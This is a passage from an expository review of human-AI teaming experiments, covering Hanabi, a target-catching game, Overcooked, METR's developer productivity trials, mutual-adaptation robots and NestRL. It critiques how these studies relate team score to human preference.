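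The larger study suggests that people disliked the learned agent in 2021 because of how it played, not because it was learned. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best rated. This method trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had no private conventions, so the agent takes a hint to mean only what it literally reveals about the cards. A stranger can understand much of what such an agent does, even though its play is learned.

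### Five partners in a game of catching targets

In Hanabi, an agent that misunderstands its partner usually both annoys the partner and lowers the score. Mayer and colleagues used a game in which an agent can annoy people and still score well. A person and an agent move around a circular arena and catch targets worth up to 15 points each. The person clicks on a target and the software steers them towards it. The screen marks the target each player is pursuing and shows the person's score, the agent's score and the team's total.

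The five agents were versions of one planning program, which looks for the most valuable sequence of up to three catches:

| Agent | How it chooses targets |
|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans as if it were alone, without information on what the person is pursuing |
| Omit | Avoids the person's current target and anything the person will catch on the way |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the half of the arena away from the person |
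| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses after each catch for about as long as the person has recently been taking |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets |

Each of 287 people in the United States worked with two of these agents in three-minute rounds, once with at most 5 targets on screen and once with at most 15. After each pair of rounds, they rated both agents on eight statements and chose the one they preferred. The agents changed colour between the two settings, so participants had reason to think they were meeting four agents instead of two, which made them less likely to repeat their first choice just to be consistent.

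The Ignorant agent scored more points itself than any other agent, while its human partners scored the fewest. Its teams nevertheless did well. They had the highest average with few targets, and with many targets they were about level with the Omit agent's teams. People still rejected it in most cases. The share of pairings in which people chose each agent was:

| Agent | Few targets | Many targets |
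|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

(These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. Mayer and colleagues revised it in October 2025 and kept the same abstract.)

The Omit agent's results are the most encouraging for designers. It was popular in both settings, and its teams scored only slightly less than the Ignorant agent's with few targets and slightly more with many. The difference with many targets was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that consideration improved the score, but consideration evidently lowered the score little, if at all. This makes sense because when the agent leaves a target that the person is about to catch, it can use the time to catch another.

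Mayer and colleagues compared teams only with other teams, not with either member alone, so the result they call early evidence of complementarity isn't evidence of it in the usual sense.

People's preferences also depended on the number of targets. With few targets, the most popular agent was the Bottom-Feeder, which left the valuable ones to the person. With many targets, there were enough for both players, and the Bottom-Feeder won fewer than half of its pairings, presumably because spending its time on nearly worthless targets looked foolish. The Divide agent became more popular as the number of targets increased. A system that learned someone's favourite agent in one setting could therefore choose badly for the same person in another.

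### Equal scores or a chance to contribute

Mayer and colleagues next tried to predict people's choices from five objective measures, using the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. The measures were the person's score, the agent's score, the gap between the two, the number of "steals" (targets that the person was pursuing first but the agent caught) and how often the players' paths crossed. In both settings, people tended to choose agents whose scores were closer to their own. When there were few targets, they were much less likely to choose agents that made more steals. Neither player's own score had a clear effect.

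Mayer and colleagues conclude that people dislike inequality and want a partner that lets them contribute. They also infer that the players' performance did not drive the choices. The second conclusion is doubtful because the gap is calculated from the two scores. When the agent is ahead, the gap is the agent's score minus the person's, so a preference for a small gap can't be distinguished from a preference for a higher score for oneself and a lower one for the agent.

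Consider three partners with the same team score:

| Partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 30 | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| Z | 60 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

Someone who chooses X over Y may want equal scores or may enjoy catching more targets. The choice between X and Z is more informative, because a person who cares only about equality should be indifferent, while a person who wants to contribute more should choose Z. Mayer and colleagues found that people minded being behind the agent more than being ahead of it. This suggests that playing a substantial part in the team's success mattered more to them than strict equality.

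Steals complicate the explanation further, because an agent that takes the person's targets raises its own score, lowers the person's and interrupts what the person was doing. The Ignorant agent did this most often. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing two agents, one that scores far more than the person but never takes a target the person is pursuing, and one that scores about the same as the person but regularly takes such targets. If people rejected only the second agent, that would show that interference matters more to them than unequal scores.

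Participants' choice of agent also affected neither their $5 payment nor which agents they played with afterwards. They had been told to aim for a high team score, but they lost nothing by choosing a partner that made the game more pleasant. With a bonus for the team's score, more of them might have chosen the Ignorant agent.

### How well ratings and scores predicted choices

The five objective measures correctly predicted people's choice of agent 62% of the time in both settings. The eight ratings did so 84% of the time with few targets and 81% with many. Mayer and colleagues tested both on choices they had not used to fit the model, which prevents a model with many measures from scoring well just by fitting chance patterns.

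A crude rule does about as well as the objective measures. Suppose we predict that people will always reject the Ignorant agent, and toss a coin when it isn't in the pair. The Ignorant agent is in four of the ten possible pairs. With few targets people rejected it 80% of the time, so if every pair had the same number of participants, we would be right

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

of the time. With many targets, the figure is 61%. The objective measures may therefore have done little more than identify the one agent that took no account of its partner.

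We can do better still by predicting that everyone will choose the more popular agent in each pair. On the published choices, this rule would be right about 70% of the time in both settings, although that is a little optimistic because we use the same choices to make and test the predictions. Since the rule treats everybody alike, researchers who want to show that a measure captures something about individual taste should compare it with this 70% rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

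The ratings passed that test, but they had an advantage because the same person rated both agents, on side-by-side forms, and then chose between them. Someone who had already decided to choose the blue agent could easily have rated it higher on every statement. Some of the statements were also close to the choice itself. With many targets, the best predictor was the rating of whether the agent was "fun to play with", and it would be odd if people regularly chose the agent they found less fun.

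So the high accuracy shows mainly that people are consistent from one minute to the next. It is of limited use to a designer, because the ratings are available only after the person has tried both agents, when the designer can just ask which one they prefer. A harder test would be to collect the ratings on one day and offer the choice on another, or to predict one person's choices from other people's ratings.

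It seems worth asking people whether an agent understood their intentions and whether it had a similar playing style, because both ratings predicted their choices in both settings. These questions come closest to asking about fit, since an agent that plays like Ana may not play like Ben. But people may also say that any partner they like plays as they do. Ratings of an agent's competence did not clearly affect people's choices in either setting. With few targets, they rated the Ignorant agent as competent as two of the others and still avoided it.

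### The effect of which agents researchers include

The correlation between score and preference depends heavily on which agents a study includes. Suppose four competent agents have the following average scores and ratings:

| Agent | Score | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |

The correlation between score and rating is zero for the original four agents. Adding an agent that plays at random, with a score of 1 and a rating of 1.5, raises it to 0.89. Adding a ruthless agent instead, with a score of 20 and a rating of 2, lowers it to −0.73. A researcher would conclude from the first set that people like high-scoring agents and from the second that people dislike them, even though only one of the five agents differs.

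Including the random agent strengthened the relationship between score and ratings in the larger Hanabi study. In the interception game, including the Ignorant agent created much of the apparent conflict between score and preference. Few developers would release an agent that moves at random, or one that can't see what its partner is doing when that information is readily available. They usually need to know how score and preference are related among agents good enough to release.

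Recruiting more participants doesn't make up for testing only a few agents. If each agent contributes one average score and one average rating, a correlation across eight agents has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and across five agents it has to exceed 0.88. Doubling the number of participants makes each average more precise but leaves these thresholds unchanged. Researchers can also be misled if they pair an agent's average score with each of hundreds of individual ratings and treat the pairs as hundreds of independent observations of that score.

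The measures in the 2025 Hanabi study were also correlated with one another, and some depended on which agents were in the pool. If agents that do well with other AI agents also vary their actions less and make fewer blunders, a researcher comparing eight agents could hardly tell which of these qualities people responded to. A better way to find out is to change one quality at a time, as Mayer and colleagues did by building four variants of their planning program.

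### Average preferences and individual fit

Most of the agents in these experiments did not learn about their partners. The two in the first Hanabi study were fixed. In the interception game, the Omit, Divide and Bottom-Feeder agents responded to the person's current target or position, but followed the same rule with everyone. Mayer and colleagues describe their agents as adapting to human actions to different degrees, but "adapting" here means reacting. The preference for these agents shows that people like a partner that responds to what they are doing.

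The Delay agent is a partial exception because it set its pauses from the person's last few response times, so a slow player got a slow partner and a fast player a faster one. It was otherwise the same as the Omit agent, so comparing the two shows what people thought of this adjustment. Most people preferred the agent without it, with 77% choosing Omit over Delay when there were few targets and 65% when there were many.

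These percentages come from only about 29 people if the participants were spread evenly over the ten pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. We also can't tell from them whether people objected to a partner that matched their pace or just to one that kept stopping. Adding an agent that paused for a typical person's response time, or for another participant's, would help separate these explanations. Still, the result is a useful warning that people may prefer an agent not to adapt to them, even when it measures something real about them and adjusts to it in a plausible way.

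About a fifth of choices favoured the Ignorant agent. Some people who chose it may have done so almost at random, or after an unusually good round with it. Others may have preferred a strong partner that left them to manage on their own. If so, giving everyone the Omit agent would be the best single policy, but some people would still get a partner they liked less. Having people choose repeatedly in the same setting would help distinguish these explanations.

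A preference can also be hard to interpret when the options give people different amounts of control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which people could act for themselves or use an AI that advised them, coached them or negotiated on their behalf, depending on the game. They preferred the adviser, but average gains were highest in games with the AI delegate. People weren't necessarily choosing against their own interests, because the delegate also made better offers to the other players, so even those who didn't use it gained. Someone who declined to delegate may have received much of the benefit anyway, and the group averages don't show how much that person gave up. McDonald and Gonzalez used Overcooked to examine the value of control itself.

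### When score and preference agree

Performance clearly matters to people when it is poor. People scored badly with the random Hanabi agent and disliked it, and they turned against the Bottom-Feeder when its choice of targets became obviously wasteful. A partner probably has to be reasonably competent before people care much about how it treats them.

Score and preference can also agree among better agents. The Omit agent was among the most popular and had one of the two highest team scores, and in the NestRL experiment, scores and ratings rose together. One would expect this when the same behaviour improves both. For example, an agent will save time and be less annoying if it stops blocking a doorway, ignoring hints or chasing a target that its partner is about to catch.

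Team score and human preference are more likely to conflict when an agent can raise the score by taking over the person's part of the work. The better the agent is compared with the person, the more a takeover can raise the score, so the conflict may well grow as agents improve. In the interception game, a planner that looked only three targets ahead was good enough to cause it. Such a takeover shows up in the individual players' scores and the record of steals, but not in the team score. Researchers who must rely on objective measures should therefore at least record who did the work and how often the agent got in the person's way.

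## Separating the experience of a partner from its performance

A high rating after a good game may reflect how the partner treated the person, or only that the team won. The experience can also affect the score, because people who dislike a partner may try less hard. In the first Hanabi study, some players gave up on working with the learned agent. People can also misjudge their own results, so someone who says "we did better with this partner" may be describing how the work felt more than how it went. The best evidence of such misjudgment comes from software developers.

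### How fast developers thought they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for that task.

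| Source | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 80.

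The measured times were also self-reports. Developers wrote down how long they had spent on each task, and the researchers could check many of these figures against screen recordings. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts correlated with the recorded times at about 0.6, but they misjudged the difference AI made. This is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so the developer has to imagine one of the two versions. Someone who says that an AI cook helped them is also comparing a real game with an imagined one.

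Some developers said that using AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether people were trading speed for ease, but if work feels easier, people could well believe that it is also going faster.

### What has changed since the trial

METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating the speedup much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down. The slowdown now looks out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report on a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the original trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

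METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

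So people's preference for AI distorted the objective measure. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no benefit. Games have a similar problem if people can leave early. Players who can't stand an agent quit, so the agent's average score comes mostly from people who got along with it.

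Meanwhile, self-reported gains have grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that matter little. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

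A newer design lets everyone work with AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a program run faster, using one of two AI models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't hold back unsuitable ones. The same design would work for comparing an adaptive partner with a fixed one.

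The difference between perceived and measured benefits also appears across studies. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and productivity. They found that 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of results from objective measures. This doesn't prove that people overestimate the benefits, because the two groups of results often concern different outcomes. Some questionnaires also leave no clear way to report harm. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool had no effect or that it made things worse.

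### Giving people control over the same agent

Researchers can study experience separately from performance by keeping an agent's policy constant and changing one thing about how people work with it. McDonald and Gonzalez's two Overcooked experiments show why this helps. In the first, 59 people compared an agent trained only in self-play with one trained by a method called behaviour shaping. In four of the five kitchens, people scored higher with the behaviour-shaped agent and usually preferred it. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, it had no advantage in either. Score and preference therefore agreed, but because the agents had different policies, people may have liked the better one for its results or for something else about how it played.

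Behaviour shaping also produces an agent that people can control. Its policy is

π(a | o, ω)

where ω is a set of numbers that describe the behaviour someone wants. In training, the agent earns the usual team reward plus a personal reward of ω₁ for each dish it delivers, ω₂ for each onion it puts in a pot and ω₃ for each dish it fills with soup. The values of ω change at random from game to game and can be negative, so a single policy learns to act differently under different settings. For the second experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez reduced these to two controls, one for onions and one for dishes, and labelled the values −1, 0 and 1 "Discourage", "Neutral" and "Encourage".

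Each of 116 people played in two kitchens. In each kitchen they played three rounds with a controllable partner, three with a partner whose random settings they could see but not change, and three with a partner whose random settings were hidden. They then chose one of the three for a tenth round. Every dish earned them a bonus, so there was money at stake in the choice. After each round, they rated their partner on a scale with 21 steps. A regression gave the following effects on the ratings, in steps:

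| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible settings instead of hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Controllable settings instead of hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more point of score | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

The effects in the first two rows are for rounds with equal scores. All the effects are statistically significant except 0.39 and 0.18. Winning clearly improved the ratings. Having control increased enjoyment slightly more than an extra point (one delivered dish) did.

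The comparison between visible and hidden settings best isolates the effect of information, because the settings were random in both and only the information differed. Seeing the settings made the partner seem more predictable, but not clearly more enjoyable. Predictability alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why people enjoyed having control.

The effect of control is harder to interpret because people could choose settings that suited them, so the controllable partner behaved differently even though its policy was the same. McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted for the average effect of each setting, but Ana may do well with a setting that is bad for most people. To separate control from fit, researchers could later give Ana a partner with the settings she had chosen, but not let her change them. If she still preferred the controllable partner, that would show she valued control itself.

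People also gave higher ratings to partners that seemed to follow the settings they were given, especially when people had chosen those settings themselves. Each additional point of agreement that the partner had followed its settings was associated with 0.57 points more enjoyment for a partner with fixed settings and 0.73 points more for a controllable one. A partner that offers control and then ignores people's choices may therefore disappoint them more than one that never offered control.

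McDonald and Gonzalez estimate that most people in every kitchen would choose the controllable partner for the final round, after adjusting for their scores with each partner. In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one of the two jobs and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people value predictability over score, because a partner that sticks to one job is easier to anticipate.

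The other two kitchens don't clearly support this. In Counter Circuit, people were split between encouraging only onions and encouraging both jobs, and neither gave the best average score. In Forced Coordination, most people encouraged both jobs, which makes sense because the AI has to do both there. People may have wanted to keep one job for themselves, or may not have known which settings scored best. The two controls have three positions each, which makes nine combinations, and participants had tried at most three in each kitchen. Showing them the average score for each combination before the final choice would reveal whether they were knowingly giving up points.

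### Slowing the same agent to human pace

In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez varied the speed of an Overcooked agent without changing its policy. In one study, 91 people worked with the agent while it acted on every frame of the game. In another, 85 people worked with the same agent, slowed by pauses between its actions. The pauses were drawn from recordings of people playing together. Each person played 20 rounds.

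Roessling and colleagues divided the average score of human-AI teams by that of human pairs or AI pairs, whichever was higher. This ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human pace. Both are below 1, so the human-AI teams did not achieve complementarity at either speed. The increase overstates the benefit of the slower pace, because slowing the agent lowered the AI pairs' scores. For example, if human-AI teams delivered 6 dishes at either speed, while AI pairs delivered 46 at full speed and 8 at human pace, the ratio would rise from 0.13 to 0.75 without any improvement in the human-AI teams. Roessling and colleagues say that the slower pace did not improve overall team performance.

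The AI's speed affected who did what. At full speed, people did more of every job than the AI, perhaps because the AI couldn't work well with such a slow partner. At human pace, the AI concentrated on putting onions in pots, and people did more of the plating and delivering. A measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

These results come from two separate studies, so differences between the participants could have contributed. The agent had also trained only with partners that acted as often as it did. Slowing it down made human partners more like those it had trained with, and training it with slow partners might have helped as much. Roessling and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about their teammate but report only what happened in the game, so we don't know whether people found the slower agent more pleasant. The experiment also doesn't test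 adaptation to individuals, because the agent's pace was based on people in general. The Delay agent in the interception game did match each partner's pace, but most people preferred the version that didn't.

### Tracing an effect through the score

Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect on ratings passes through the score. It combines two regressions:

score = a × partner + …

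rating = c × partner + b × score + …

Here partner is 1 for the new partner and 0 for the old one. The new partner's indirect effect on the rating, through the score, is a × b. Its direct effect is c, so the total effect is c + a × b. Suppose the new partner raises the score by 2 dishes (a = 2), each dish raises the rating by 0.3 points (b = 0.3), and the partner raises the rating by another 0.4 points at any given score (c = 0.4). The total effect is then 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1 point, 60% of which comes through the score.

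*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study three-person teams disposing of bombs in a version of the video game Minecraft. An AI adviser watched each team and sent it written suggestions about teamwork, such as how to balance the workload, but did not tell it where the bombs were. After each mission, participants rated both their team and the adviser.

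The analysis compared kinds of team instead of kinds of partner. Bendell and colleagues classed teams as high or low in "taskwork potential", which covered sense of direction and gaming experience, and in "teamwork potential", which covered social skills and attitudes to groups. Teams with high potential gave higher ratings. The share of this effect that passed through the team's score was:

| Rating | Effect of teamwork potential | Effect of taskwork potential |
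|---|---|---|
| How well the team worked together | 35% | 67% |
| Satisfaction with the team's planning | 46% | 76% |
| Adviser improved the score | 8% | 9% |
| Adviser improved coordination | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Adviser was trustworthy | 7% | 13% |

The score accounted for much of the effect on how people saw their own team. It accounted for little of the effect on how they saw the adviser, and the part it did account for was not statistically significant. Bendell and colleagues suggest that people may not have regarded the adviser as part of the team. But the study also found no clear sign that the advisers improved performance, so people may have been right not to give them credit or blame for the score. The finding doesn't hold for all AI partners, since the score had a large effect on ratings of the AI in McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, where the AI did much of the cooking.

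The percentages also need caution because Bendell and colleagues could not assign people's skills at random. Experienced gamers might score well and also enjoy the missions more for reasons unrelated to their scores, and the analysis would count part of that enjoyment as an effect of the score. The 1,095 missions came from only 276 people, one of whom took part in 131, so the missions are not independent evidence.

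### Why adjusting for the score can mislead

Even if researchers assign partners at random, this problem remains when they adjust for the score. The score depends partly on the partner, so teams that reach the same score with different partners may contain different kinds of people.

In the following example, a team scores 2 more dishes with partner A than with partner B, and 2 more with a skilled player than with a beginner. Skilled players enjoy the game more and rate any partner 5, while beginners rate any partner 3. Half of the people paired with each partner are skilled.

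| Player | Partner | Dishes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | A | 8 | 5 |
| Beginner | A | 6 | 3 |
| Skilled | B | 6 | 5 |
| Beginner | B | 4 | 3 |

Both partners have an average rating of 4, which correctly shows that the choice of partner makes no difference to the ratings. But a researcher who compares only the teams that delivered 6 dishes will find that B is 2 points more popular, because those teams pair B with skilled players and A with beginners. A regression fits all four rows perfectly with

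rating = score − 1 − 2 × (1 if the partner is A, otherwise 0)

Mediation analysis would report that A raises ratings by 2 points through the score and lowers them by 2 points directly. Neither effect exists.

In this example, comparing people of equal skill would solve the problem. In practice, researchers can't measure everything that affects both scores and ratings, such as how well someone is concentrating that day. This is less of a problem for McDonald and Gonzalez's estimates at equal scores than in this example, because everyone played with all three kinds of partner and the regression allowed for each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. But if being able to choose settings made someone concentrate harder in those rounds, those estimates could still be misleading.

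If researchers assign partners at random, comparing average ratings without adjustment gives a sound estimate of the partner's total effect on experience, including the pleasure of winning. To find out how much winning contributes, they would have to vary success at random as well. In Hanabi, they could randomly give each pair an easy or a difficult deck and compare the ratings, although a difficult deck might also be less fun for other reasons. When results arrive later, as with an advertisement or a job application, researchers can collect the ratings before anyone knows the outcome.

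Researchers could also try to make two partners score equally by weakening the better one. This is riskier, because whatever they change may also affect the experience of working with that partner. For example, Roessling and colleagues' agent shared the work differently when it was slower.

### One index or separate results

A 2026 article in *National Science Review* proposes merging performance and experience into a single index. This would help a company that has to rank agents and choose one for everybody. Separate measures can also become so numerous that studies are hard to compare. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, while individual studies typically used about five.

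An index that adds score and rating counts success twice if a higher score improves the rating. Suppose the index is half the number of dishes plus half the rating, and each extra dish raises the rating by 0.5 points. An extra dish then adds 0.75 to the index instead of the intended 0.5. Removing the score's effect on the rating would require an adjustment that can go wrong.

Score and rating also have different units, so researchers have to rescale them before adding them up. A common method gives the worst agent in the study 0 and the best 1 on each measure. The ranking can then depend on which other agents are in the study:

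| Agent | Score | Rating | Index without S | Index with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Q | 16 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| R | 15 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| S | 0 | 3 | – | 0.00 |

P ranks first among the original three agents. Adding S, which nobody would want to use, puts Q first because the 4-point difference in score between P and Q then counts for less. Fixed scales, such as 0 to 25 for Hanabi scores and 1 to 7 for ratings, would prevent this reversal, but researchers would still have to decide how many points of score a point of rating is worth.

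McDonald and Gonzalez combine the two goals differently, by widening complementarity to include people's preferences. An experience that neither the person nor the AI could have had alone may well be valuable. But if "complementarity" covers both a team that outperforms its members and a team that its human member enjoys, readers can't tell which one a study has demonstrated. McDonald and Gonzalez showed that people enjoyed having control over a partner, but they didn't compare this with playing alone.

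An index is most useful for a particular decision, when the people affected have agreed on the weights before seeing the results. It is a poor general measure of adaptation to individuals, because it applies the same weights to Ana, who would give up points for a pleasant partner, and to Ben, who wouldn't. If researchers publish each person's score and rating with each partner, readers can apply different weights and see whose best partner changes.

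## When the person adapts too

A team's score can rise because the agent has learned about the person, the person has learned about the agent, or both. When each partner changes in response to the other, the adaptation is mutual, and the score can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Suppose a person and an agent must each choose one of three salads to make, and they succeed only if they choose the same one. They can't talk, and each makes its first choice at random. After a failure, each partner either sticks with its own salad or switches to the one the other just chose.

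| Who switches after a failure | Success on the first try | Success on later tries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 33% |
| Only the person | 33% | 100% |
| Only the agent | 33% | 100% |
| Both | 33% | 33% |

The scores are the same whether the person adapts or the agent does. If both adapt, they keep swapping choices, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side, and the scores look as if neither had adapted. Mutual adaptation works better if one partner leads and the other follows, so an agent needs some idea of how willing its partner is to follow.

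### A robot that learns how far it can lead

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa built a robot that estimates this willingness (*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, 2017). In one of their tasks, a person and the robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn it either way, but one way is better, and they can't turn it while they push in different directions. If the person starts with the worse way, the robot can go along with it or keep pushing the better way.

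The robot models two things about a person: limited memory and adaptability. According to *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), the model assumes that people base their decisions on their last few interactions with the robot instead of the whole history, which also keeps the robot's calculations manageable. The thesis *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017) defines adaptability as the probability that a person switches to a strategy the robot has just shown them. The robot can't observe adaptability directly, so it starts with every level equally likely and revises its estimate when the person gives way or refuses.

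As a simplified example of how the robot could use this estimate, suppose that half of all people are flexible and switch after 80% of disagreements, while the rest are stubborn and switch after 10%. The better way is worth 10 points more, and each failed attempt to persuade the person subtracts 2 points.

| Refusals so far | Chance the person is flexible | Chance they switch next time | Expected gain from insisting |
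|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 18% | 23% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 5% | 13% | −0.4 |

The robot should therefore insist twice and then give way.

In experiments with people, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that teams did better with this robot than with one that only adapted to the person, and that people trusted the two robots about equally. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a short overview with the same title as the thesis, attributes the improvement to the large number of people who adapted to the robot. A robot that always insisted on the better plan performed best by definition, but people trusted it less.

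The people changed their plans because the robot insisted, so knowing who changed doesn't settle who deserves the credit. It's also debatable whether the robot's behaviour suited its partners. It treated flexible and stubborn people differently, but the flexible ones ended up with the robot's plan and only the stubborn ones got their own way. The trust ratings suggest that most people didn't mind much, though someone can trust a robot and still wish it had turned the table the other way.

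### Why an agent must assume something about its partner

The robot relies on a fairly simple assumption about how people change. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning method is guaranteed to cooperate well with every possible adapting partner, so any agent needs some assumption of this kind.

In their setting, two players called Alice and Bob repeat a simple game forever. We can think of it as a version of the lever game described earlier, with ten levers that each pay 1 point when both players pull the same one. Alice knows the payoffs but not how Bob chooses, and his choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. She aims to do as well, on average in the long run, as she would have done by always pulling the single lever that works best with this particular Bob.

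An unforgiving Bob can make this impossible. He might cooperate on one lever until Alice pulls a different one, then switch permanently to a safe option with a lower reward. Alice can't know which lever he has in mind, so she may ruin the partnership on her first move. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that a real partner might also retreat to a safe strategy after early disappointments. Some of the Hanabi players described earlier gave up on their agent.

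Their main result is stronger because it holds even if Bob always forgives. Whatever has happened before, if Alice commits to one lever for good, her long-run average will be the same as if she had pulled it from the start. The proof considers two kinds of learner:

- If Alice eventually settles on one lever, Bob can choose at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he cooperates only on the lever she was least likely to pick. She will probably match him one time in ten, when another lever would have matched every time.
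- If Alice never stops experimenting, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with a lever and choose at random until she has stayed longer than that. Any lever would pay 1 point a round if she persisted, but she nearly always gives up too soon.

A learner that might do either can't escape. With N levers, there is always a forgiving Bob with whom Alice's average falls short of the best lever's by at least about

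½ × ((N − 2) / N)²

which is 0.32 points a round for ten levers.

This is a worst-case result about a game that never ends. Bob has to know exactly how Alice learns and use that knowledge to frustrate her, which few human partners would do. For some learners, he may need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with every forgiving partner whose strategy is also computable. Agents may therefore still be able to learn to work well with people, but the theorem shows that they need to assume something about how people adapt.

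In one of their examples, a much more ordinary partner, Bob, expects Alice to do whatever she has done most often so far. If she has pulled lever 1 a hundred times, he won't follow her to lever 2 until she has pulled it 101 times. If she tries lever 2 for only 50 rounds, she scores nothing in those rounds, even though lever 2 would be just as good in the long run. People with strong habits may behave somewhat like this, in which case a short test of a new agent with an experienced person could badly underestimate the agent.

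Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt for sensible reasons. One version of this assumption is a hierarchy in which level 0 players follow a fixed strategy, level 1 players adapt to level 0 players, and level 2 players adapt to partners who are also adapting.

### NestRL's three levels

Biswas and colleagues used this hierarchy to train NestRL. Their version of Overcooked has a divided kitchen and three possible salads, each needing one ingredient from each side. The two cooks can't talk, so they have to settle on the same salad by watching each other. A round has five short episodes with the same partner, and the agent can use what it saw in earlier episodes.

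| Level | Training partners | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (a hand-written program for each salad) | Always makes its own salad |
| 1 | The level-0 programs | Waits to see what its partner is making, then follows |
| 2 | Ten level-1 agents | Chooses first and lets its partner follow |

The training partners don't learn while the next level trains. This matters because agents that train together tend to develop private conventions. When Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together, the pairs succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others. The success rate of agents trained one level at a time fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with unfamiliar partners.

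The level-1 agents committed to a salad after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. This works well when the partner has already chosen, but two agents that both wait can get stuck. Agents trained only with fixed partners succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners, but 35% to 63% of the time with unfamiliar level-1 agents. Training the same kinds of agent with level-1 partners raised their success with unfamiliar ones to 68% to 92%. The level-2 NestRL agent committed first in about 80% of episodes, and when it did, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time.

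This is a sensible way to deal with a partner who adapts, but it requires little adaptation to the individual. If everyone is willing to follow, an agent that always makes the tomato salad should do well. GPT-6.1, an OpenAI language model with no training for this game, succeeded in 89% of episodes with the same level-1 partners, compared with 82% for NestRL.

### Probing what a partner can do

In a harder version, there are six salads and each partner can make only two of them. Leading isn't enough here, because the partner may be unable to follow. The NestRL agent picks up an ingredient and waits for a reaction. Partners who could use the ingredient picked up one of their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. The agent almost always waited for its partner to handle a suitable ingredient before putting its own on the plate, which it couldn't undo.

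NestRL succeeded in 77% of these episodes and GPT-6.1 in 33%. But very little of NestRL's success came from recovering after a bad first choice. The first ingredient it chose suited the partner in 87% of episodes. When it didn't, NestRL switched to a suitable one 61% of the time, and only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded. Successes after a switch therefore made up less than 2% of all episodes.

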